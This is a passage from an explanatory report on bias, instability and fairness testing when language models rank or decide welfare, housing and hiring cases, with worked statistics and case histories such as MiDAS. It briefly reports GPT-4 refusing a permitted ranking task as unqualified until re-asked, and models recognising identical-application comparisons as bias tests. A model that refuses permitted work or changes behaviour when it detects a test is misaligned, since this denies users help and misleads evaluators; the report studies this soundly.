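This experiment also helps to explain the equal splits. When the applications were otherwise identical, the models ranked people of different races equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models may therefore simply treat identical cases identically, without hiding a preference. Alternatively, they may have been responding to an apparent test for bias. Without any hint, they described such comparisons as bias tests in 89% of cases, but in only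 2% when the applications varied in quality. Either way, a test with identical applications reveals little about how a model would rank real ones.

The null result has limits. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, mostly switched off the models' written reasoning, and signalled race only through names. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but they couldn't in lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's own appeals on the newer models, the differences pointed in the same direction as before, though they could again be due to chance. Appeals for help may bring out a bias that job applications don't.

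### Telling a model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy for bias is an instruction in the prompt, because an agency can write one without access to the model's weights. The evidence on whether it works is mixed. Of the seven studies in the review by Omar and colleagues that tried to reduce bias, four changed the prompt and three used an algorithm to alter the model. Six of the seven reported an improvement, but most of these studies used older models and short, artificial prompts.

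The improvement may not hold in ordinary use. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, such warnings were no longer enough once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. An agency that tests its instruction only on examples without such details could easily conclude, wrongly, that it has solved the problem.

Specific guidance may work better than a general warning. In one study from the review, GPT-3.5 showed bias about age, disability and income when a question gave little context, and less when the researchers supplied the missing facts. Models may rely on stereotypes when facts are missing. A caseworker could similarly give the model the eligibility rules and state why a claimant left a job.

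Even a good instruction covers only what its author thought of. Telling a model to ignore race would not stop it from giving less to someone who drinks. The author has to say which facts count and for what purpose, and then check that the model's answers change as intended.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

A model that treats every group alike can still produce a useless ranking. Pokharel and colleagues tested this with the records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. There were 243,253 possible pairs of families, so the researchers selected pairs at random, each with a 40% chance, which left about 97,000. Two small models, Llama 3 and an early DeepSeek model, chose one household from each pair.

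The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with a method called rank centrality. It works like a long random walk in which each step leads from one household to another that the model chose over it. The more time the walk spends at a household, the higher that household ranks.

Each model ranked each group twice. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Where there are two figures, each comes from one of the two runs.

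| Group | Llama 3, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | Llama 3 and the VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and the VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

DeepSeek's two rankings of young people were practically unrelated, so a teenager near the top in one run could have been anywhere in the next. Llama had a slight tendency to rank households lower when they scored higher for need on the VI-SPDAT, the official questionnaire, while DeepSeek did the opposite. Neither model's rankings correlated much with the city's other score, which measures medical frailty (correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.16).

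The researchers looked for the answers that best predicted a household's position in the rankings, and found that these changed from run to run. Among families, living in a car moved a household one way in Llama's first ranking and the opposite way in its second. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings, including one about whether an abusive relationship had caused the person's homelessness. Someone who finds that question too painful to answer could move up or down the list as a result.

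The researchers also checked which ranking best predicted who had received intensive housing help. They scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a household that got help above one that did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, none of the rankings scored above 0.57. A low score doesn't prove that a ranking is bad, because who got help also depended on which homes were free at the time, and caseworkers may have made mistakes.

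In a separate experiment, eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose which household in each of ten pairs should get the better housing. The pairs came from earlier research. GPT-4 at first refused, stating that it wasn't qualified, so the researchers repeated the request until it chose. When the models received only an estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other models leaned towards the one at lower risk.

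One policy puts the most vulnerable first, the other tries to get the most lasting benefit from each place, and both have defenders. In the United States, federal policy requires homelessness services to take vulnerability into account. The base prompt mentioned households' needs and the limited resources but gave no rule for weighing them, so the models applied their own. A city that chose a model without noticing which policy it favoured could change its housing policy by accident.

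### Circular triads and the consistency coefficient

In their June 2026 follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues explain how an agency can check a model's comparisons for contradictions before relying on a ranking. The simplest contradiction is a circular triad, in which a model chooses household A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three can agree with all of these choices.

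Suppose that a model compares five households, A to E, and makes these ten choices:

- A beats B, C, D and E.
- B beats C and D.
- C beats D and E.
- D beats E.
- E beats B.

The households have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are two circular triads. In the first, B beats C, C beats E and E beats B. The second is the same with D in place of C.

With hundreds of households, nobody could find the triads by eye, but it is possible to count them from the wins alone. In any group of three that is not circular, exactly one household beats both of the others. A household with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 groups. For n households, this gives:

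circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all households

Here, five households form 10 groups of three, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, which leaves 2 circular triads. The largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if it is even. For five households this is 5. The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, compares the two numbers:

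coefficient = 1 − circular triads / largest possible number = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6

A coefficient of 1 means there are no contradictions. With many households, a model that chose at random would score about 0.

In the example, A clearly deserves the first place in transitional housing. If there is a second place, it is less clear who should get it. B and C have two wins each, and B beat C, but B lost to E, which lost to everyone else. The answer depends on how the agency combines the choices, and the household that misses out will probably never know that.

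The researchers calculated the coefficient for three small models on the St. Louis records. They also ran each ranking twice and measured the agreement between the two results with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

| Model | Families, coefficient | Families, agreement between runs | Young people, coefficient | Young people, agreement between runs |
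|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

These rankings are far more stable than those in the earlier paper, even though both papers used Llama 3 and the same household records. The switch from Spearman's correlation to Kendall's tau can't explain the improvement, because tau usually gives lower values. The new prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homelessness services again within two years, allowed ties and required a short explanation. The researchers say that asking for an explanation made the choices more consistent. They also refined the prompts for consistency and kept randomness low, but did not test how much each change contributed.

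The inconsistency in the 2025 paper was therefore not a fixed property of the model. Even with a value of 0.88, the two runs still put 6% of pairs in opposite orders, which is about 14,600 pairs for 698 families.

A stable ranking can also rest on contradictory choices. Qwen2.5 had the highest agreement between runs in both groups but the lowest coefficient, with about 5% of its sets of three families circular. When a model makes tens of thousands of comparisons, many of the contradictions average out, so the ranking looks steadier than the individual choices behind it. Conversely, a program that shuffled the households at random before each run and answered every question according to that order would have a coefficient of 1, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next.

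An agency can estimate the coefficient by having the model compare every pair in a sample of 30 households, which takes only 435 comparisons. If the coefficient is low, the model's choices conflict with one another, and collecting more of them won't fix this. If the coefficient is high but the rankings differ between runs, more comparisons should help.

Sometimes a model named one household and then, in the same answer, gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used another model to work out which household was the intended choice. In a real service, a caseworker who read only the decision would not notice the contradiction.

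### Consistent bias and arbitrary rankings

A high coefficient doesn't mean a ranking is fair. Suppose a model always puts households with a foreign surname below the rest, and orders the households within each group by need. Its ranking will be the same every time and contain no circular triads, so its coefficient will be 1 even though it discriminates against every household with a foreign surname. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge in *Can LLMs Rank?* that their measures can't detect this kind of bias, and they did not compare racial groups. The new prompt told the models not to rely on stereotypes or moral judgements, but the researchers did not test whether the models followed this instruction.

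The opposite problem is a ranking that treats groups equally on average but is arbitrary for individuals. If 100 households, half Black and half white, are competing for 20 homes, an unstable model might give about ten homes to each group in every run. A comparison of group averages would then show no disparity. But a mother who has fled a violent partner might come fifth in one run and sixtieth in the next, so whether she gets a home would depend on which run the agency happened to use.

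Some people consider a lottery a fair way to share out scarce places, even though it is arbitrary. An open lottery gives everyone the same known chance, and nobody has to pretend that the losers needed help less. An unstable ranking is also arbitrary, but it is presented as a measure of need, so the mother in sixtieth place may be told that others were more vulnerable when the model's own choices don't support this.

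Human caseworkers are also inconsistent, and when two households are almost equally in need, any method has to choose between them somehow. Pokharel and colleagues draw on Creel and Hellman to argue that arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when one system makes decisions on a large scale. A caseworker's quirks affect only that worker's clients, but a model's quirks can affect every household in a city, or in every city that uses it.

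The official VI-SPDAT scores are not a reliable standard for checking the models' rankings, because critics have found racial bias in the VI-SPDAT and it predicts outcomes poorly. A model that matched the scores perfectly would reproduce that bias. The low correlations in St. Louis therefore do not prove that the models judged need badly. The large differences between two runs of the same model are stronger evidence against the 2025 rankings. Both runs used the same households' answers, so at least one run must have ranked many households wrongly.

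## Why biased outputs cost vulnerable people more

Many of the biases measured in recent models are small, including those in Gemma's summaries and Lukk's rankings. But the size of a bias doesn't reliably predict the harm it does, which also depends on whether anyone corrects any resulting mistake and what the affected person loses in the meantime.

### Dependence on one provider

A customer wrongly refused a loan can try another bank, but someone who loses a disability benefit cannot apply to another government, and charities are usually too small to replace the lost support. In the United States, for example, the food stamp programme, SNAP, provides nine meals for every one from emergency food pantries, according to *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown*.

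A budget dispute in Congress delayed or reduced many SNAP payments in November 2025. Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, surveyed people as the payments began to lapse. Of respondents, 72% did not have enough food, benefits or money for their basic needs, and 81% could not prepare for another week of delay. Once the payments arrived, the share without enough fell to 49%. A model that wrongly refuses a claim can leave a household without this money for much longer.

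A delayed payment can also cost the recipient more than the sum delayed. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a woman's £400 monthly payment, then restores it three months later and pays her for the missed months. If she had no savings, she may have borrowed at a high rate and lost her flat after missing her rent. The back payment won't cover the interest or get the flat back. Getting the decision changed can also take hours on hold to a helpline, which are harder to find for someone who works shifts or looks after a disabled child.

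### Errors that nobody appeals

Unequal access to appeals can turn a modest difference in error rates into a large one. In an invented example, 10,000 fluent English speakers and 10,000 people who need an interpreter are entitled to a benefit. The agency wrongly refuses 4% of the fluent speakers and 6% of those who need an interpreter. Half of the wrongly refused fluent speakers appeal, but only a tenth of the others do, perhaps because they can't read the refusal letter. In both groups, 80% of appeals succeed. After appeals, 2.4% of the fluent speakers and about 5.5% of those who need an interpreter are still wrongly refused.

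| | Fluent speakers | People who need an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the benefit | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 400 | 600 |
| Appeal | 200 | 60 |
| Win their appeal | 160 | 48 |
| Still wrongly refused | 240 | 552 |

The general formula is:

uncorrected errors = people × wrongful refusal rate × (1 − appeal rate × success rate)

Before appeals, people who need an interpreter have 1.5 times as many errors in their cases as fluent speakers. After appeals, they have 2.3 times as many. If the agency cut their error rate to 4% and changed nothing else, 368 of them would still be wrongly refused. If it left the error rate at 6% but helped half of them to appeal, 360 would be. In this example, unequal access to appeals does slightly more damage than the model's bias.

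The number of successful appeals would also be misleading. The agency would see 160 from fluent speakers and 48 from people who need an interpreter, and might conclude that the system was treating the fluent speakers worse.

Appeal rates can be low in practice. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private health plans for older and disabled Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans for people on low incomes, 47% of appeals succeeded in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

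In the UK, people refused Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider before they can appeal. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that the DWP left 780,000 awards unchanged at this stage between 2013 and 2020. Of these claimants, 46% went on to appeal, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* shows that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions at a hearing. An official could mistakenly take this figure to mean that 97% of the decisions were right, when most of them never reached a tribunal.

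People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rates don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the claimant supplies new evidence. The figures are averages for all claimants, so they don't show whether appeal rates differ between groups as much as in the invented example.

Agencies can make it easier to appeal. In DWP research, PIP claimants asked for clearer communication and for the reconsideration form to come with the decision letter. But even a successful appeal can come too late. The number of people waiting for a PIP appeal almost quadrupled in four years, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*.

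### False fraud accusations in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. The case is evidence of what happens to people who can't easily challenge a decision, although MiDAS was not a generative model and the main complaint about it was the number of false accusations rather than discrimination between groups.

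*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people falsely accused at more than 20,000. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts it at about 40,000 and gives an error rate of 93%. The most detailed figures come from the state's own review, described in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). Claimants had settled 4,955 cases through appeals, while 62,784 had led to a fraud penalty and no appeal, so only about 7% of the cases went to appeal. When the state reviewed the rest, it reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator.

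The review also found that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. The wrong findings were expensive for them because fraud carried heavy penalties.

Many of the accused had little chance to respond. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A claimant named Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address and then found him guilty by default. The state claimed he owed more than $25,000 and took money from his wages, so he worked 12-hour days to make up the difference.

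Others lost their homes or went bankrupt, as Carr describes. The state returned more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, but about 500 had still not claimed their refunds in 2019 (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). In January 2024, after a wait of nearly nine years, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people who had sued over damage that refunds did not cover.

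Some of the agency's later changes addressed these problems. Trained staff have made every fraud decision since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The agency also agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, and to delay collecting money during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Delaying collection helps even when the decision is wrong, because claimants still have money for rent while they contest it.

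### Nationality and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

*AI & Social Welfare* (2025), a briefing from the European AI & Society Fund, which funds campaigners, summarises Amnesty International's investigation of the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013, the tax authority used an algorithm to find applications that might be inaccurate or fraudulent. The algorithm rated applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud and suspended their payments.

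The algorithm caused only part of the harm. Officials interpreted the rules rigidly and recovered money ruthlessly, so a high risk score could lead to a debt that a family could not hope to pay. Some parents lost their jobs or were evicted, and some couples divorced. Under more forgiving rules, the same biased score might have led to little more than an unnecessary check. An agency can therefore limit the harm from a biased model by changing the consequences of its output as well as the model itself.

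### Mistakes that stay on file

A wrong decision can affect later decisions about the same person. Carr reports that people MiDAS had accused were still failing credit checks years later, which made it harder for them to rent a home.

An LLM could spread this kind of mistake further because it also draws on caseworkers' notes. Suppose a man misses an appointment because the letter went to his old address, and a caseworker writes "failed to attend". A year later, a model summarises his file as showing "a history of poor engagement", and an official gives his application a low priority. Even if he proves the letter went to the wrong address, the old note may stay in the file for the next model to summarise. People who have depended on services for years have the longest files, which contain the most old mistakes that a summary could repeat.

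If the agency fine-tunes a model on its past decisions, his case could also affect strangers. The model would learn to link missed appointments with low priority, including for other people whose letters went to the wrong address.

### Unusual lives and revealing details

A model learns the most common patterns in its training data, so it is more likely to make mistakes about people whose lives are unusual. Most texts about a child living with an adult describe the adult as a parent. A summary might therefore call a grandmother "the mother", and she could lose an allowance for relatives who take in children. A model might also treat a refugee as a possible fraudster because their papers give two dates of birth, even though clerical errors of this kind are common when people flee without documents.

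Older systems have made similar mistakes. According to the European AI & Society Fund, Amnesty found that Danish fraud algorithms flagged households in which several generations lived together. In Serbia, a charity gave a woman named Mirjana about €170 towards her daughter's funeral. A government database recorded the gift as income, and she lost her social assistance.

Models could get worse at representing people with unusual lives as language models write more of the web. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) notes that training on generated text can make a model less likely to represent rare cases. An agency could cause the same problem on a smaller scale by fine-tuning a model on summaries written by an earlier one.

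Vulnerable people's files also contain more proxies, details from which a model can infer characteristics such as age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose between two job candidates, and changed only one candidate's name and graduation year. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely than before to choose an older candidate, although no prompt stated anyone's age.

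A benefits agency often can't remove dates from a file, because a claim may depend on when someone left a job, a hospital or a violent partner. Each of these facts can also trigger a stereotype. In one triage audit, mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use all distorted priorities, and an applicant for supported housing could easily have all three in their file.

### One model in many offices

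Suppose that 10,000 people each apply for three benefits, each run by a different office, and each office wrongly refuses 6% of applications. If the offices' mistakes are unrelated, about two people will be wrongly refused all three benefits (10,000 × 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06). If the offices all use a model that wrongly refuses the same people each time, 600 people will be. Both cases produce 1,800 wrongful refusals, but in the second case they all fall on people who are left without any of the three benefits.

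Different models can make similar mistakes too. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The share of candidates excluded this way rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. The average was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of the overall rise came from models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which is what employers want, but the differences between groups came from bias.

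In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm is less dangerous than it seems. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will miss out however many algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm excludes more people only when each applicant must reach a fixed score. It might also make discrimination easier to detect, because there is only one system to examine.

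The effect of a shared model depends on whether a public service has a limited number of places. Transitional housing in St. Louis does, so a shared model would change who gets a place but not how many people do. Most benefits have no such limit, and anyone who meets the conditions should be paid. If offices share a model for these benefits, its mistakes can leave people with nothing when another office would otherwise have paid them.

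Asking several models for a second opinion offers limited protection, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, so the problem may persist as models improve.

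### Comparison with human decisions and delay

Caseworkers make mistakes and discriminate too, so a biased model could still be an improvement. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect. They also report that in 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and that about 7% died while waiting. In some programmes, outcomes depend more on which official handles the case than on its facts.

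A faster model can even reduce the average wait while making more errors. Suppose that caseworkers take eight weeks and wrongly refuse 4% of eligible people, while a model takes two weeks and wrongly refuses 6%. If putting a refusal right takes another 40 weeks, the average waits are:

- caseworkers: 8 + 0.04 × 40 = 9.6 weeks
- model: 2 + 0.06 × 40 = 4.4 weeks

Most applicants would be better off with the model, and for someone about to be evicted, six weeks could decide whether they keep their home. But of every 10,000 applicants, the model would wrongly refuse 200 more than caseworkers would. The calculation also assumes that every mistake is eventually corrected. If few of the people wrongly refused appeal, most of them will never receive the money, and the average will not show this.

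Evaluations can also easily compare a model with the wrong version of the existing process. Magesh and colleagues worked with eight Colorado officials who handle unemployment claims. In some weeks, a small fine-tuned LLM helped the officials draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and in other weeks they worked alone. Reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

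Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31%, although there were only 90 comparisons and the difference could be due to chance. But they also preferred the drafts that officials wrote alone during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Compared with working alone, using the model saved officials an average of only four seconds and did not clearly improve quality. The officials in the trial may have been more skilled than usual, or may have done better because they had no backlog. If it was the lack of a backlog, hiring more staff might help claimants as much as buying a model would.

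The model seemed to help two officials whose drafts were otherwise weaker than their colleagues'. If that result holds with more people, models could make decisions depend less on which official a claimant gets. That consistency would be a clear gain if the model were fair, but with a biased model, claimants could no longer hope for a more sympathetic official.

### What claimants say about speed and errors

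The value of a faster decision depends partly on what claimants want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the UK for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asking about AI in general rather than LLMs in particular.

In the first survey, 987 Americans compared public servants with an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more claims. They rated their preference for each combination of speed and wrongful rejections from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In a second survey, of 1,462 people in the UK, the figure was 5 points.

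Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide. They scored an average of 5.9 points lower in the American survey and 5.7 points lower in the British one. The differences are modest, but claimants scored lower on average for every combination tested.

A possible reason comes from a third survey, in which 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave almost as much weight to avoiding wrongful rejections as other participants did, but only about half as much to speed. This is a problem for officials who justify AI by the harm that delays do to claimants. However, all the participants came from an online research panel, which may miss people in the middle of a crisis, who need a quick decision most.

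People who don't claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the American survey. In the British survey, they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The British claimants' guesses about everyone else were close to correct. Officials who have never claimed benefits may make the same mistake, and a poll of the general public won't correct it, because most respondents aren't claimants.

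The researchers also told some British participants that people could appeal against a wrongful rejection. Participants believed this, but it had no clear effect on their willingness to let AI decide. The surveys did not identify which claimants would suffer the extra rejections, so they can't show what people would accept if they knew the errors would fall mostly on people like themselves.

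## Testing a system for discriminatory outcomes

An average error rate doesn't show which claimants suffer the errors. To find out, an organisation has to test the system on files like the ones its staff handle. Suppose a council plans to use an LLM to recommend whether to approve emergency rent payments. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what the system influences, what counts as a disadvantage and which groups might suffer it.
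2. Take a random sample of past files and make matched versions that differ only in the applicant's identity.
3. Run every version several times and compare the differences with the model's normal variation.
4. Have experienced staff decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the model's output, then compare its error rates between groups.
5. Repeat the comparisons for combinations of characteristics, such as disabled women.
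6. Run the tests again whenever the model, the prompt or the rules change.

### Defining the disadvantage

Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data specialists for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute. The interviews were mostly about systems that select or score people. The study excludes generative AI, but its measures work for any yes-or-no output. Some of the specialists describe the disadvantage in everyday language before they choose a statistic. For the council, the disadvantage might be "people who qualify get no money". For a tool that writes summaries, it might be a missing diagnosis, which approval rates would not reveal directly.

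A fraud check can disadvantage someone even if the investigator finds nothing wrong. Testing should also cover groups beyond those the law protects, since models have treated people differently for being homeless or having a drinking problem.

### Matched cases and repeated runs

A matched test is based on a standard called counterfactual fairness. A researcher named Helwegen put the principle simply in CBS's *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, an article from the Dutch statistics office: the outcome must stay the same if a sensitive characteristic is switched. More formally:

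P(Y_a = yes | X = x, A = a) = P(Y_b = yes | X = x, A = a)

A is the person's actual group, and X is what the agency knows about her. Y_a is the model's answer for her as she is, and Y_b is the answer she would have received if she had belonged to group b.

Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a file tests for only some kinds of sex discrimination. A mother who left work to raise children might not have done so if she had been a man, so other facts in her file could also be different. Working out which ones requires assumptions about cause and effect, and Weerts found that Dutch public bodies hardly ever use counterfactual measures because they are so complex. Changing only the title is easier to carry out and explain, but it can't detect the harm from a rule that penalises employment gaps, because both versions of the file contain the gap.

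The swap has to cover pronouns, titles and words like "widow". An agency should leave out files that would not make sense after the swap, as Rickman did. It should also leave out cases where the characteristic properly affects the decision, such as a claim for a maternity grant.

How often an LLM changes its answer to an identical prompt depends partly on the question. Young and Matthews cite a test in which one medical system changed its answer in 2.2% of pairs of identical prompts about moving patients to intensive care, but in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Other research they cite found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even when researchers set the models to answer the same way every time.

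Suppose the council runs 400 unchanged files through the system twice, and the recommendation differs in 9% of them. It then runs a woman's and a man's version of each file, and the recommendation differs in 12%, or 48 files. The extra three percentage points could be due to chance, but the direction of the differences is more informative. Random variation should favour each sex in about 24 of the 48 files. If the man's version gets the better recommendation in 36 and the woman's in 12, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

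Young and Matthews reduced this variation by giving both versions of a case the same seed, the number that determines the software's random choices of tokens. An agency can do the same if its supplier lets it set the seed.

Names are a convenient way to signal ethnicity, but they also carry other information. If the council compares "Henrietta" with "Shanice", the model may respond to a difference in class as well as race. Adding "Kayleigh", which in Britain suggests a white working-class family, would help to separate the two effects. A particular name can also have other associations, perhaps because of a celebrity, so Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group.

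Even well-chosen names can't substitute for every other clue to a person's group. Young and Matthews describe an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which different clues to the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of the bias. The council should therefore test the clues that appear in its own files, such as country of birth or dialect.

### Selection rates and error rates

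For real decisions, the simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets a particular outcome. The council can compare two groups by dividing one rate by the other:

ratio of selection rates = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

In an example from Weerts, software selects 60% of the men who apply for a job and 33% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.55. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, which researchers call demographic parity.

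Other differences between the groups, such as work experience, may explain part of such a gap. In the same example, the software selects 80% of both men and women with a lot of experience. Among those with little experience, it selects 40% of men and 30% of women. Most of the overall gap arises because a smaller share of the women have a lot of experience. But if women have less experience because they did more unpaid care, and the job doesn't require experience, adjusting for it would hide indirect discrimination.

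The ratio can also make a serious gap look trivial. If the council approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the council refuses the second group twice as often.

Selection rates take no account of who is entitled to the money, so the council also needs error rates:

false-negative rate = eligible applicants refused / all eligible applicants

false-positive rate = ineligible applicants approved / all ineligible applicants

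A system has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same for every group. In fraud screening, a "positive" is an application that the system flags as suspicious, so a false positive puts an honest person under investigation.

To calculate these rates, the council must know the right answer for each case. Weerts points out that fraud agencies usually know it only for people they have already investigated, so they can't reliably estimate either rate. Investigating a random sample would solve this, but some specialists said investigators see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. The council has a similar problem if it learns of wrongful refusals only through appeals. It could instead ask experienced staff to reassess a random sample of refusals.

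### Why fairness measures conflict

Two more measures help explain the conflict. The true-positive rate is the share of faulty applications that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. In this invented example, both are 60% for each group, but applications from group B are twice as likely to contain a serious error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
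| With a serious error | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 80 |
| True-positive rate | 60/100 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Precision | 60/100 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 40/900 = 4.4% | 80/800 = 10% |

An honest applicant in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation, even though a flag is equally reliable for both groups. The result follows from the definitions:

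false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision)/precision × base rate/(1 − base rate)

The base rate is the share of applications with a serious error, here 10% for group A and 20% for group B. If it differs between groups, the other three measures can't all be equal unless the system makes no false accusations or catches nobody. Suppose the agency reduced group B's false-positive rate to 4.4% and still caught 60% of its errors. Precision would then rise to 77% for group B but stay at 60% for group A, so a flag would be less reliable for group A. The selection rates would still differ.

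No calculation can determine which measure matters most. An agency that sends investigators to people's homes has good reason to care about the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest people it wrongly flags. An agency that gives out money should probably look first at how many eligible people it refuses. Any agency should also question the base rates, which can reflect past investigators' choices about whom to check.

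### How many cases a test needs

Small differences are hard to detect in real decisions. Suppose the council's true approval rates are 80% for one group and 77% for another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap (the significance level). A formula from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, gives the number of people for two groups of equal size:

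n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between two groups, from 80% to 77%, requires about 2,900 decisions per group. Detecting a gap of 10 points, from 80% to 70%, requires about 290. Many charities would take years to collect 2,900 decisions about each group.

Comparing error rates takes more people than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the applicants. If half of the council's applicants are eligible, it needs 200 applicants to get 100 eligible ones. In an example from Singh and colleagues about predicting income, comparing true-positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

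The figure of 2,900 applies to independent samples (different people in each group). Matched cases need far fewer files, because both versions of a case share the same circumstances. If the recommendation differs in 5% of pairs, about 430 pairs are enough to detect a three-point gap. If an unstable model raises that share to 12%, the council needs about 1,040 pairs.

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations auditing their own systems could reverse the burden of proof. The council would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and approve the system only if the data showed that the real gap was smaller. Conversely, Weerts notes that with thousands of cases, even a gap of 0.1 percentage points can be statistically significant. The council must therefore also judge whether a gap is large enough to matter.

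### Combinations of characteristics

A system can treat men and women equally on average, and British and foreign applicants equally on average, but still discriminate against foreign women. Suppose the council has the same number of applicants in each of these groups:

| | British | Foreign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% approved | 70% approved | 80% |
| Men | 70% approved | 90% approved | 80% |
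| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Separate comparisons by sex and by nationality would find nothing.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status make 60 groups. If the council tested each group at the 5% level, it could expect about three false alarms from a fair system. Correcting for this makes real gaps harder to detect.

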